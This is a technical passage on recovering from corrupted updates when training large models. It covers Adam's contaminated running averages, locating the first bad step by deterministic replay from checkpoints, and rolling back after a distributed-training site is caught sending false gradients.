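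A bad gradient also changes Adam's running averages, which affect later steps. At each step, Adam replaces its average of squared gradients, v, with

β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

where g is the new gradient and β₂ sets how slowly old values fade. Altenbernd and Wiesner used β₂ = 0.999 in their fault experiments, while the K2-Horizon models used 0.95. The table compares the two settings for the earlier example, in which a fault changes a gradient from 1 to 1,000 for a single step.

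| β₂ | v just after the fault (normally 1) | Steps until half of the excess is gone | Steps until the excess falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | About 1,000 | 693 | About 6,900 |
| 0.95 | About 50,000 | 14 | About 210 |

While v is too high, Adam changes this weight too slowly. The other average, of the gradient itself, causes errors sooner. Adam usually multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new gradient, so the fault adds 100 to it in the first step. Of that, 90 remains in the next step, then 81, and so on. These amounts add up to 1,000, so only about a tenth of the wrong movement happens in the corrupted step. If the software undoes that step's change to the weights but keeps the averages, most of the wrong movement will still happen.

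Gradient clipping does not prevent this. In a model with 128 million weights and a usual gradient norm of 1, a corrupted entry that clipping reduces to 1 is still about 11,300 times the size of a typical entry.

Skipping a step works only if the software discards the corrupted gradient before Adam uses it, so a loss alarm comes too late. Once Adam has used the gradient, the software has to restore the weights, optimizer state, data position and random seeds from the same clean checkpoint.

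A run can also discard the optimizer state. The largest K2-Horizon model started its second training phase with only the weights from the first, and the developers raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps while Adam built up new averages. After a fault, discarding the state would remove the contaminated averages but not the errors already in the weights.

Even restoring the optimizer state doesn't help if the checkpoint already contains the cause of the instability. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes an experiment that skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and went back to an earlier optimizer state. This only delayed the spikes, which suggests that the instability was already in the weights and optimizer state, not in individual batches.

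### Dating the first corrupted update

The loss doesn't reliably show when an error began. Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results on defective GPUs and found that the first wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. If training is deterministic, engineers can find when the error began by replaying the run from a trusted checkpoint on healthy hardware and comparing the result with each saved state.

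Suppose the checkpoint from step 10,000 is trustworthy and an alarm goes off at step 11,000. If the replay matches the saved state at step 10,250 but not at step 10,500, the first corrupted update is between steps 10,251 and 10,500. All later saved states will also differ. The replay takes almost no extra computation because it also repairs the run, since its state at step 10,500 is correct and training can continue from there.

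Saving a hash of the weights and optimizer state after every step would show the exact step where the error began without storing more checkpoints.

Engineers with spare machines can save time by replaying all the intervals in parallel, each from its own saved starting state. In the table, a GPU corrupted updates 10,400 and 10,900.

| Interval | Starting state | Replay matches saved end state? | Saved end state |
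|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001–10,250 | Clean | Yes | Clean |
| 10,251–10,500 | Clean | No | Polluted |
| 10,501–10,750 | Polluted | Yes | Polluted |
| 10,751–11,000 | Polluted | No | Polluted |

The third interval matches on replay even though its weights are wrong throughout, because the GPU made no new error in it. A match shows only that the steps within an interval were computed correctly. A checkpoint is clean only if every interval between it and a trusted checkpoint matches, so here the run has to restart from step 10,250.

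This also limits the use of faster searches. Aupy and colleagues (2013) suggest testing stored checkpoints one by one from newest to oldest, or using a binary search to find the last clean one. Both methods need a test that can tell whether a saved state is correct by itself, and replaying a single interval can't do that. If engineers replayed only the third interval in the table and saw a match, they could look for the error in the fourth and restart from step 10,750, which is polluted.

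Parallel replay takes as much total computation as a single replay. Dividing the original cluster into four groups would save little time, because each group would run at about a quarter of the speed. Parallel replay is useful mainly when a company can borrow machines from other work.

### Rolling back after tampering

A defective chip usually leaves some evidence of when it began to fail, but a tamperer can choose when to start and which updates to change. Once an audit catches one false update, all of that source's unaudited updates are in doubt.

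Suppose four sites train a model together and an auditor recomputes 1% of each site's updates. At step 50,000, the auditor catches site B sending a false gradient. About 500 earlier audits of site B found nothing, but if site B had already sent 299 false updates, the audits would have had a 5% chance of missing them all. The safest restart point is the last state before site B's first unaudited update, which is often the state when it joined the run.

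The operators can avoid losing that much work by auditing all of site B's earlier updates in order and restarting from just before the first false one. The audit needs the weights from every step, but the run saved them only every few hundred steps. If the sites also stored the summed gradient from each step, the auditor can rebuild the weights between checkpoints by repeating only the optimizer steps. The auditor then recomputes only site B's gradients, which is a quarter of the original work. The sums from 50,000 steps take up about 13 TB for a model with 128 million weights and 750 TB for one with 7.5 billion.

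DiLoCo needs much less storage because the sites combine their updates only once per round. With 100 local steps per round, the smaller model would need about 130 GB.

The stored checkpoints and summed gradients also need protection. If site B keeps the only copies, it can replace them with versions that hide the false updates. The other sites should store hashes of each checkpoint and sum as soon as the run produces them. They should also keep the data schedule and site B's original commitments, since the auditor needs both to show that an earlier update was false.

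A short retention period helps a tamperer. If the sites delete checkpoints after two weeks, a false update that goes undetected for longer leaves them no clean copy to restore. A tamperer can also do harm with false updates that are meant to be caught, because each one may force the other sites to repeat work. The operators should therefore exclude the suspect site before they restart.

Operators may reasonably decide not to roll back at all after a small hardware error, since most of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested did little harm to accuracy. That result gives little reassurance about tampering, because an attacker may have chosen changes that affect behavior ordinary tests do not measure.
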